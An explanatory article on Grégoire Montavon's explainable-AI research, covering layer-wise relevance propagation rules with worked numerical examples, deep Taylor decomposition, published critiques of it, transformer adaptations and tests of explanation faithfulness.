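# Grégoire Montavon on layer-wise relevance propagation and explainable AI

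## Montavon's work and what he means by an explanation

Grégoire Montavon is a machine learning researcher in Berlin who works on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the study of how to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. He helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a neural network's output backward, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs. He was lead author of the paper on deep Taylor decomposition, which derives some of LRP's rules mathematically. He has written nearly all of his texts with others, so most of the positions associated with his name are joint ones.

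### Career and credit

Montavon received a master's degree in communication systems from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in 2009 and a doctorate in machine learning from the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin in 2013, according to *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*, his profile page at the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). He was working in TU Berlin's Machine Learning Group when LRP appeared in 2015. He was a guest professor at Freie Universität Berlin from 2022 to 2025, according to the university's directory entry for former members, also titled *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*. During that time he also led a research group at BIFOLD. On 1 April 2025 he became a professor at Charité – Universitätsmedizin Berlin, the city's university hospital, with a new BIFOLD group on explainable machine learning in medicine. He told BIFOLD that the group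 aims for explanations that are "informative and actionable for medical experts".

Sebastian Bach (who now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin), Alexander Binder, Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Bach and Binder contributed equally. According to the paper's contribution statement, Montavon was one of four who conceived the theory, and he and Bach wrote the code for the experiments on handwritten digits. Fraunhofer HHI's later history, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, names Müller and Samek as the team's leaders. Deep Taylor decomposition is more clearly Montavon's own. He is first and corresponding author on *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*,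 written with Lapuschkin and others, which won the journal *Pattern Recognition*'s 2020 best paper award.

In 2019 Springer published *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, which Montavon edited with Samek, Müller, Andrea Vedaldi and Lars Kai Hansen. Its 22 chapters fall into six parts: the case for transparency, methods for interpreting models, methods for explaining their decisions, the evaluation of explanations, applications, and software. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) is the book's overview of LRP. Montavon wrote another chapter alone, comparing gradient-based with propagation-based explanations on three formal properties.

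The best source for Montavon's basic vocabulary is an earlier tutorial, *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), which defines interpreting, explaining and understanding a network.

### How a network arrives at a score

A deep neural network is a sequence of layers, and each layer is a set of simple computing units, the neurons. The first layer holds the input, for example the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. A neuron further up takes the values of the neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In most of Montavon's work that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

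aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ)

Here aₖ is the value, or activation, of neuron k, the aⱼ are the activations one layer below, the wⱼₖ are the weights and bₖ is the bias. For example, if a neuron has weights 3 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 1 and 2 give 3 − 2 = 1, and the neuron is active. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

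In a network that classifies images, the last layer has one neuron per class. Each neuron's value is the output score for its class, written f(x) for an input x, and a high score means strong evidence for that class. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Montavon and colleagues explain the pre-softmax score.

The gradient of f at x is the list of its slopes, one for each input. The slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when input i increases slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, so the gradient takes little computation even for very large models.

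Each operation here is simple arithmetic. The difficulty comes from stacking nonlinear steps. A weight that matters for one image can have no effect on another, because the ReLU above it outputs zero. Bach and colleagues attribute the opacity of such classifiers to this nonlinearity.

### Interpretation, explanation and two kinds of understanding

Montavon and colleagues try to make sense of networks that have already been trained. Researchers call this post-hoc interpretability, as opposed to designing a model whose structure people can read from the start. Within this approach, the three authors distinguish between two words that are close to synonyms in ordinary speech.

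An *interpretation* maps an abstract concept into a domain that humans can understand. The concept is typically a class such as "boat", which exists inside the network only as an output neuron. Images and texts are suitable domains, but undocumented input features and abstract vectors that represent words are not.

An *explanation* is the collection of input features that contributed to the decision on one example. Each feature usually has a relevance score, which is the share of the output that the method assigns to it. Colouring each pixel of a photograph by its relevance score produces a heatmap.

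The tutorial's technique for interpretation, activation maximization, makes the difference concrete. One searches for the input x that maximizes

log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

The first term rewards inputs to which the network gives a high probability of the class, and the second penalizes inputs far from zero, with strength λ. The search ends in a prototype, a synthetic picture that the network assigns to the class with great confidence. With this penalty, the prototypes are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. Replacing the penalty with a statistical model of real images can give more natural pictures. But if the image model dominates the search, the prototype will look realistic even when the network has learned something wrong. Montavon and colleagues therefore accept an image model that is slightly too weak when the goal is to check a network.

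A prototype provides little information about any particular photograph. Forcing the search to stay near the photograph doesn't solve this, because as the constraint tightens, the prototype turns into the photograph itself and carries no information. For a given example, it is more useful to ask which of its features make it representative of the class, and an explanation identifies those features.

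The tutorial also restricts the word "understanding". A *functional* understanding characterizes a network's behaviour from the outside, while a *mechanistic* understanding would cover its inner workings and what its internal layers represent. Montavon and his co-authors seek only the functional kind. The restriction applies to the result. LRP uses every weight and activation on its way back through the network, but the resulting heatmap shows how much each pixel contributed, not which neuron detects what. Berlin researchers later studied internal mechanisms and learned concepts, in a second wave of work that Fraunhofer HHI dates to 2018–2023. Two methods from that wave build on LRP.

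### What would change a score and what makes it up

The word "contributed" is still ambiguous, even for a very small model. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ with input (0, 2), so the score is 2. The gradient is (3, 1).

Sensitivity analysis, a long-established technique, scores each input's relevance by the squared slope: Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)². Another technique, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the input's value: Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ.

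| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 2 | |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | |
| Sensitivity analysis | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. Changing x₁ has the larger effect on the score, since each unit added to it raises the score by 3. But x₁ is zero in this input, so the whole score of 2 comes from x₂. The sensitivity scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which for this function is 10 at every input. The gradient × input scores add up to the score itself. This property is called conservation, and a method that has it is a decomposition of the output.

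Montavon and his co-authors want the decomposition. On images of handwritten digits, they observe that a sensitivity heatmap marks the pixels whose change would make a digit belong more or less to its class, but does not show what makes it belong there now. Bach and colleagues had raised the same objection two years earlier, because the value of a function at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there.

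A decomposition must be measured from a root point, a reference input at which the function equals zero. The scores (0, 2) use the origin as the root point, but the function has other roots. The nearest root to the input (0, 2) is (−0.6, 1.8), and measuring from there gives shares of 1.8 and 0.2, the same nine-to-one ratio that sensitivity analysis gave. If the inputs are brightness values, which cannot be negative, the origin is the only root and (0, 2) is the only answer. What the score is made of therefore depends on the reference, and deep Taylor decomposition is largely a way of choosing that reference neuron by neuron.

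Gradient × input also conserves the score in a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the whole input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. One can then add up the pixel scores within each region, and the regional totals still sum to the output, which helps when an image has a million pixel scores, too many to read separately. In practice, though, the heatmaps are poor. When Montavon and colleagues applied the technique to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 38% of the total relevance was negative, far above the proportion of pixels that actually count against the class. They attribute this to the root point, which is close to zero and so has too little in common with the digit being explained. They recommend LRP instead.

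### Whether a model has to be simple

Montavon and colleagues dispute the common belief that simple models are easier to interpret than complex ones, to which linear models and small decision trees owe much of their popularity. They argue that carefully designed techniques have helped explain some of the deepest networks in use, and that scientists who once gave up predictive power for a readable model no longer face the same choice. Samek and Müller (2019) go a little further in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the Springer book, writing that researchers can now apply deep networks "without sacrificing interpretability". Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) still centred their review of the field, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, on post-hoc explanations.

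Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the opposite view for decisions that affect people's health or liberty. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she urges the use of models that are interpretable by construction and denies that they must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. She also reports that in her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpretable models let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions significantly.

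Rudin's second argument is that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She is referring to explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. Such an imitation can mislead badly, for example by predicting re-arrest from race when the original uses only age and criminal record, because the three are correlated. LRP and gradient × input train no second model. They compute their scores from the network's own weights, so her argument, as she frames it, does not apply to them. Their scores may still be unfaithful, meaning that they do not reflect how the model actually reached its prediction. Bach and colleagues themselves point out that conservation neither singles out one decomposition nor guarantees a meaningful one.

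Rudin's objection to heatmaps is harder to answer. She writes that a heatmap shows where the relevant information is but not what the network does with it. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially alike. Those were attention maps, and a method that starts from the score of one chosen class may separate the two better, but her general point still holds. For example, no list of separate shares can distinguish √(x₁x₂) from (x₁ + x₂)/2 at the input (2, 2). Both functions equal 2 there, and gradient × input gives both the explanation (1, 1), yet setting either input to zero reduces the first function to zero and the second only by half.

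This limit is built into the tutorial's definitions, which cover only a list of contributing features and a functional understanding. Newer work tries to reduce it. BIFOLD lists explanations based on interactions between features, or on abstract concepts, among the aims of Montavon's current group. Scores for interactions could distinguish the two functions above. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) scores concepts instead. It puts a linear layer of concepts in front of the network and divides the output among them, still conserving the total. Concepts are better units for the reader than pixels, though the result is still a list of shares.

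How far Rudin's case counts against Montavon's programme depends on the data. For tables with meaningful columns, she has direct comparisons of accuracy. The tutorial cites successful applications of explanation methods, but it doesn't test an explained network against a readable model on the same task. For images, she grants that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define, though she thinks one can build some of it in without losing accuracy. She also concedes that even an explainable model would have revealed the fault in a network for reading chest X-rays, which had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, a sign of the equipment used rather than of disease. Montavon and his co-authors use heatmaps for this purpose, to catch the Clever Hans effect, in which a model predicts correctly from an accidental feature of the data. A heatmap can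 expose such a fault without giving a defendant or a patient what they need to contest a decision. Montavon's group now works on both kinds of data. One of its first projects at Charité, with the German Heart Center, is to find the clinical variables that predict cardiac outcomes, and Rudin would want to see a simple model tried first on a task like that.

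## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides up a prediction

LRP divides a score in small steps, one per layer, whereas gradient × input does it in a single step. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues explain why the single step fails. It is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the whole network by its slopes at one root point. An image has thousands of dimensions, so the network has many root points, but few of them resemble real images, and networks behave erratically on inputs that don't. The gradients of very deep networks are also noisy. A single neuron is much easier to handle because it computes only a weighted sum and a threshold.

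### From the score back to the pixels

LRP starts with a forward pass, which computes the prediction, and stores the activation of every neuron. The user then picks a class to explain. Montavon's code tutorial *Implementing Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2016, later updated) uses a photograph that the image classifier VGG-16 scores at 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". To explain "castle", Montavon sets the relevance of that output neuron to 11.0 and the relevance of all the others to zero.

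The backward pass distributes this relevance over the layers below. Let Rₖ be the relevance of neuron k, and let Rⱼ←ₖ be the share of it that goes to neuron j one layer down. Two equations govern the shares:

Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ  and  Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ

Under the first equation, neuron k passes down exactly as much relevance as it received. Under the second, the relevance of neuron j is the sum of what it receives from the layer above. Together they give Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ, so the total is the same in every layer and the pixel scores add up to f(x). Conservation therefore holds however each neuron's relevance is split among the neurons below it.

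### The propagation rules

The basic rule, LRP-0, splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its weighted sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ) · Rₖ

Montavon computes each layer's relevance in four steps. He calculates the weighted sum of the inputs to each neuron in the layer above, divides that neuron's relevance by the sum, sends the quotients back through the weights, and multiplies the results by the lower layer's activations. This takes about as much computation as a gradient.

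In a ReLU network without biases, using LRP-0 in every layer gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input, so LRP differs only when it uses other rules. In the formulas below, w⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if negative and zero otherwise.

- **LRP-ε** adds a small positive number ε to the denominator: Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ)) · Rₖ. Some relevance disappears at each neuron, and neurons with a small weighted sum lose the largest fraction.
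- **LRP-γ** strengthens the positive weights: Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ)) · Rₖ.
- **LRP-αβ** treats positive and negative contributions separately: Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ − β · aⱼw⁻ⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼw⁻ⱼₖ) · Rₖ, where α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.
- **The z⁺ rule** is the case α = 1, β = 0, which ignores negative contributions: Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ) · Rₖ. LRP-γ approaches it as γ grows.

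A ReLU neuron with inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, 1, −1) and no bias outputs 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which is the relevance to divide among its inputs.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.91 | −0.73 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | −2 | 2 |
| z⁺ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |

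Every rule except LRP-ε conserves the output, but the relevance assigned to the third input ranges from −2 to 0. As Bach and colleagues warned, conservation alone does not determine how to divide the output. Conservation is also only approximate in most real networks, because part of a neuron's weighted sum may come from its bias, which is not an input.

### Why different layers get different rules

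In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues choose α and β partly by looking at the heatmaps. For a network that reads handwritten digits, α = 1 produces only positive relevance, spread fairly evenly along the strokes. With α = 2, a few places turn negative, such as a gap in the upper loop of an 8, and negative relevance makes up 5% of the total. With α = 3, negative relevance rises to 30% and appears in seemingly random places. They recommend z⁺ as the default for hidden layers, and α = 2 when a user needs negative relevance or the heatmap is too diffuse.

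Montavon and his co-authors later used different rules in different layers. For VGG-16, they applied LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-ε in the upper convolution layers and LRP-γ in the lower ones. Near the output, each neuron mixes evidence for many classes, and LRP-0 keeps the negative contributions that distinguish one class from another. In the middle layers, LRP-ε removes noise. Near the input, LRP-γ spreads relevance over a whole feature instead of isolated pixels.

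The pixels need a rule of their own, because a black pixel is information and not the absence of an input. The zᴮ rule measures each pixel from the lowest possible value l where the weight is positive, and from the highest possible value h where it is negative:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ((xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ − hᵢw⁻ᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ − hᵢw⁻ᵢⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Empty background can then receive relevance. For example, Montavon's heatmap of a 3 has two red bars beside the digit, where ink would probably have turned it into an 8.

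### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition gives a mathematical reason for some of these rules, z⁺ among them. Montavon and colleagues treat the relevance of a neuron as a function of the activations one layer below. They find a root point ã of that function and use the first-order terms of the Taylor expansion there as the shares:

Rⱼ←ₖ = ∂Rₖ/∂aⱼ (at ã) · (aⱼ − ãⱼ)

In the example, the relevance is max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃). The inputs come from ReLU neurons and cannot be negative, so the root point should not have negative values either. Montavon and colleagues look for it by shrinking the excitatory inputs, those with positive weights, until the neuron switches off, while keeping the inhibitory input fixed. Along this path the inputs are (2t, t, 1) and the relevance is 3t − 1, which reaches zero at t = 1/3, so the root point is (0.67, 0.33, 1). Subtracting it from the actual input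 gives (1.33, 0.67, 0), and multiplying by the slopes (1, 1, −1) gives shares of (1.33, 0.67, 0), which is the z⁺ result. The third input gets no share because its value is the same at both points.

The path contains a root only if the bias is zero or negative, because a positive bias could keep the neuron active even when all its excitatory inputs are zero. For networks that others had trained, the team treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that can absorb relevance.

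Repeating the step in lower layers also requires assuming that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive, nearly constant factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. The relevance is then another ReLU function of the layer below, with its weights and bias multiplied by cₖ, and the same search works. The z⁺ rule yields relevance of this form, but its factor is not strictly constant. In the example, the factor for the first input is 1.33/2 = 0.67. If that input falls from 2 to 1, the factor falls to 0.5. Montavon and colleagues argue that in a real network the factor depends only weakly on the neuron's activation, because two nested sums over many neurons dilute the effect. This makes the assumption plausible for wide layers, but doesn't limit how much error can build up over many layers.

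### The two-digit experiment

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on images of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to output 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 was present and 0 if not. The other digit, from 4 to 9, was a distractor. They compared the network's output with the sum of the pixel scores. The mean gap was 24.5 when they expanded the whole network at the nearest root point and 0.0 when they used deep Taylor decomposition. In a network with two hidden layers, the gaps were 14.7 and 0.0. They also tried a variant in which they trained an additional model to predict each neuron's relevance instead of assuming a constant factor, and its gap was 6.0.

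These numbers are less informative than they seem. The zero was guaranteed, because the paper proves that its rules conserve the output. Part of the 24.5 comes from the set-up, because the search for a root stopped once the output fell below a tenth of its original value, which left about a tenth of the score undistributed.

The heatmaps are better evidence, though the team judged them by eye. All the methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis also put a considerable amount on the empty image border, and nearest-root expansion missed parts of the digit. Deep Taylor decomposition with the zᴮ rule covered the whole digit, with some blur. In the supplement, the older LRP rules gave sharper heatmaps than deep Taylor decomposition, but their best settings changed from one network to the next, while the deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar across networks.

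### Sixt and Landgraf's objections

The z⁺ result follows from one path to a root point, and the example neuron has many others. The nearest root, (1.33, 0.33, 1.67), gives every input a share of 0.67, including the inhibitory one. The root (0, 0, 0) gives the LRP-0 scores, and the root (2, 1, 3) gives the whole output to the inhibitory input. The neuron could receive any of these three roots as input. Its inputs cannot be negative, which rules out the result for α = 2, whose root would be (−0.67, −0.33, −1), but infinitely many other roots remain.

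Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, extend this criticism to whole networks. A ReLU network is made up of linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. The first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region where a valid root can lie.

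They then consider two cases. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root. With a root at the origin, this is gradient × input, the method deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, as they do under z⁺, the relevance one layer down also depends on how they move. The theory hardly restricts this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

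Sixt and Landgraf also tested where the root points lie, using a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights. They compared the gradient at 1,000 inputs with the gradient at the corresponding root points. For each of the four rules they tested, some root points lay outside the input's linear region. Some root points also produced the same network output as the original input, so they could not account for that output. A tiny, untrained network is enough for a counterexample, and deeper networks have many more linear regions where a root point could land, but the test doesn't measure how much the error distorts a heatmap of a trained network.

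Their last experiment did use a trained network, which answered questions about pictures of simple objects with 93% accuracy. Earlier work had found that z⁺ heatmaps for such a network highlight the right object. Sixt and Landgraf compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong one and saw no difference. The heatmaps changed only when they asked a different question. They conclude that z⁺ heatmaps do not depend on the network's last layers, a failure that the parameter-randomization test can also reveal. This is a good reason to use the mixture of rules above. They report that using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers makes heatmaps depend on the class again, though the later convolution layers still have little influence.

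If Sixt and Landgraf are right, conservation still holds, because its proof doesn't use Taylor's theorem. The derivation for a single neuron also remains one reasonable choice among several. But the theory no longer shows that z⁺ is the correct rule or that an LRP heatmap is trustworthy, so the evidence for trusting LRP has to come from experiments. A defender could answer that nobody uses arbitrary root points and that Montavon and his co-authors present the constant factor as an approximation. This is a fair defence of the heatmaps, but it doesn't show that the theory justifies choosing them over others.

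Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, the only way of dividing credit that satisfies a set of four axioms. Samek and colleagues, including Montavon, concede that the field has no accepted definition of an explanation or of the axioms it must satisfy. Montavon's more recent work still relies on deep Taylor decomposition. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes LRP as "mathematically justified" by the theory and does not address the objections in that passage.

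### Transformers and Mamba models

The rules so far assume weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and this breaks conservation. If a network computes 3 × 4 = 12, for example, gradient × input gives 12 to each factor, for a total of 24.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues, including Montavon, adapted LRP to transformers in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues did the same in *MambaLRP* (2024) for Mamba models, which process text through a running internal state instead of attention. The main idea is to treat part of each awkward operation as a constant during the backward pass:

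| Operation | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, which averages word vectors using weights computed from the same vectors | The input counts both directly and through the weights | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Normalization, which divides activations by their spread | Doubling all the inputs changes nothing, so the scores cancel out | Hold the divisor constant |
| Smooth activation functions, which multiply x by a factor that depends on x | The total changes | Hold the factor constant |
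| Gates, which multiply two signals | The total doubles | Give each signal half |

With these parts fixed, LRP-0 is again gradient × input, now applied to a simplified copy of the network. *AttnLRP* (2024), which presents another set of rules for transformers, also justifies tailored rules by arguing that plain gradient × input is fast but noisy. The simplified copy holds the attention weights constant, so a word that matters only because it directs the model's attention to another word gets no credit for doing so.

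### Finding circuits in language models

Researchers now also use LRP inside language models to find circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. The standard method, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures how much the output changes. This tests cause and effect directly, but it requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching is a shortcut that multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which Montavon did not co-author, replaces that gradient with a coefficient from LRP. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

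They tested it on sentences in which one person gives an object to another and the model must name the recipient. Using 100 pairs of prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, they measured how well each shortcut matched activation patching. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with gradients and 0.956 with LRP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. In a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, LRP found circuits about as good as those from integrated gradients, which needs more computation because it averages gradients over several steps (ten in this case).

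This is stronger support for the LRP rules than the deep Taylor argument, because activation patching measures real effects and requires no assumptions about root points. But this evidence covers the transformer rules, not z⁺ in image classifiers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also note that users must choose rules to suit each model, and that their own tests covered only small and medium-sized models on single-word predictions with a ready-made comparison prompt.

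### The normalized relevance measure

LRP assigns relevance to hidden neurons on its way back to the input, but the scores of single neurons don't show which neurons work together. Xiong and colleagues instead assign relevance to walks, which are paths through the network with one neuron in each layer. A walk's relevance may be negative, and the relevances of all walks add up to 1. The relevance of any set of neurons is the sum of the relevances of the walks that pass through it.

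Marginal and conditional relevance are defined as in probability. A neuron's marginal relevance is the summed relevance of all walks through it. Dividing the joint relevance of two neurons by the relevance of one of them gives a conditional relevance, the proportion of the flow through that neuron that also passes through the other. The total is always 1, so scores from different layers are comparable, which earlier LRP methods for hidden neurons did not guarantee. Xiong and colleagues used the measure on VGG-16 to find groups of channels in different layers that jointly respond to characteristic features of a class.

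The framework clarifies what quantity an LRP computation produces. It covers any propagation method that conserves relevance, so it cannot determine which rule to use.

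## What makes an explanation faithful

Conservation and the deep Taylor argument both allow more than one set of propagation rules, so Montavon and his co-authors need another way to tell a good heatmap from a bad one. For most networks, nobody knows which pixels a prediction really came from. They therefore look for properties that they can prove or measure without this knowledge.

### Five requirements

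*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* takes its requirements from a list that Swartout and Moore published in 1993 for expert systems, programs that reason from stored expert knowledge:

- **Faithfulness:** the explanation reflects how the model actually decided.
- **Understandability:** it uses the concepts that an expert in the field would use.
- **Sufficiency:** its vocabulary is fine and broad enough to describe the decision.
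- **Low overhead:** it needs little extra code and little labelling of data.
- **Runtime efficiency:** it is fast enough for large models and whole datasets.

The paper reduces faithfulness to two properties, conservation and input stability. Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a limited change in the scores.

An example from the deep Taylor paper shows that these two criteria are not enough. Its heatmap spreads the output evenly, giving each of the d pixels a score of f(x)/d. The scores add up to f(x), and the heatmap is as stable as the network itself, because a change of 0.1 in the output changes the pixel scores by 0.1 in total. Yet the heatmap is uniform for every image and every network, and contains no information beyond the output. A heatmap that gives the whole output to the first pixel also meets both criteria. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody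 can write down every property a meaningful heatmap needs, and that the rest must come from the choice of algorithm. But because the algorithm is what needs testing, a further criterion must connect the scores to the model's behaviour.

### Continuity and the max function

In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues call stability *continuity*: nearly equivalent inputs should receive nearly equivalent explanations. They measure violations by the largest value, over all pairs of inputs, of

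‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

which is the total change in the relevance scores divided by the distance between the inputs. Their example is f = max(x₁, x₂) for non-negative inputs, written as a two-layer ReLU network:

f = max(0, ½ max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½ max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½ max(0, x₁ + x₂))

At the input (1.01, 1), the three hidden neurons contribute 0.005, 0 and 1.005 to the output of 1.01. Under the z⁺ rule, the first neuron passes its 0.005 to x₁, and the third splits its 1.005 into 0.505 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Gradient × input assigns the full 1.01 to x₁, because the slope in x₂ is zero.

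| | Scores at (1.01, 1) | Scores at (1, 1.01) | Change ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | (0.51, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.51) | 1.4 |

As the two inputs move closer together, the ratio for gradient × input grows without limit. A deep ReLU network has many such boundaries, and its gradient can jump at each one. When Montavon and colleagues slid a handwritten 2 across an image, the output changed smoothly. The sensitivity scores of the four quadrants fluctuated strongly, but the LRP scores did not.

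It is less clear that the smoother explanation is more faithful. Near (1.01, 1), only x₁ affects the output, so the gradient describes the function correctly. But gradient × input assigns all 1.01 to x₁, even though setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 0.01. LRP's smoother explanation has a further justification here because it equals the Shapley value, which averages what each input adds over both possible orders. x₁ adds 1.01 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, for an average of 0.51.

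That justification depends on how one builds the network. A second network, max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂), computes the same function for non-negative inputs. For this network, the z⁺ rule gives (0.01, 1) at the first input and (0, 1.01) at the other. These scores are also conservative and smooth, but x₂ receives nearly all the relevance both times.

In his chapter in the 2019 Springer book, Montavon tests for conservation, continuity and implementation invariance, both in the whole explanation and at intermediate layers. Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Gradient × input satisfies this requirement because a gradient depends only on the function, but LRP with the z⁺ rule gives different explanations for two implementations of the max function.

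The tutorial's goal is only a functional understanding of the network, and by that standard the explanation shouldn't change when the behaviour stays the same. This fits badly with one possible defence of LRP, which is that networks with different inner workings should have different explanations.

The stability proof in the 2026 paper also has a gap where the max function is hardest to explain. It assumes a fixed limit on how fast the model's gradient can change. A ReLU network's gradient can jump between linear regions, so the proof holds only within one region. Smoothness protects users from noise, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

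### Pixel-flipping

Pixel-flipping tests the scores against the network's actual behaviour. Bach and colleagues introduced it together with LRP, and it works as follows:

1. Rank the features from most to least relevant.
2. Record the network's output.
3. Remove the most relevant feature that is still there, for example by painting a pixel black.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the features, plot the recorded outputs and compute the area under the curve.

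A small area means the output fell quickly, so the heatmap had found features the network needed. Suppose an output of 9 is the sum of three parts, 5, 3 and 1. Removing the largest part first gives recorded outputs of 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. Removing the smallest first gives 9, 8 and 5, which add up to 22. The even heatmap fails this test because it doesn't rank the features, so it can do no better than an arbitrary order. But pixel-flipping uses only the order of the features, so scores of (8, 0.9, 0.1) would do as well as the correct (5, 3, 1). It doesn't check the sizes of the shares, which are the reason for wanting conservation.

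For the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues ran the test on MNIST digits, blackening one 4 × 4 pixel patch at a time. LRP and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, did better than sensitivity analysis and gradient × input. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 did best. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to negative relevance, which leaves pixels that count against the class in the image longest, where they keep lowering the output.

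This is an old result on a small network, and digits are an easy case. Because the background is black, a blackened patch still looks natural, and any heatmap that merely traced the ink would lower the output quickly. Photographs are harder. Researchers have replaced patches with grey, random noise or a blur, and Montavon and colleagues warn that the result depends partly on this choice. They recommend keeping the altered image as close as possible to real data, because otherwise the network may be reacting to the damage.

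Removal tests can also disagree with one another. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two versions of a classifier for brain tumours on MRI scans. For one version they added a training objective that makes heatmaps move with the image when someone flips or crops it. The hottest point of its heatmaps fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, compared with 27% for the ordinary version. The ordinary version did better when the most relevant pixels were removed first, with an area under the curve of 0.36 against 0.41 (lower is better). But the new version did better when pixels were added back in the same order, with 0.78 against 0.73 (higher is better). The two versions tied on a third test, which removed whole regions.

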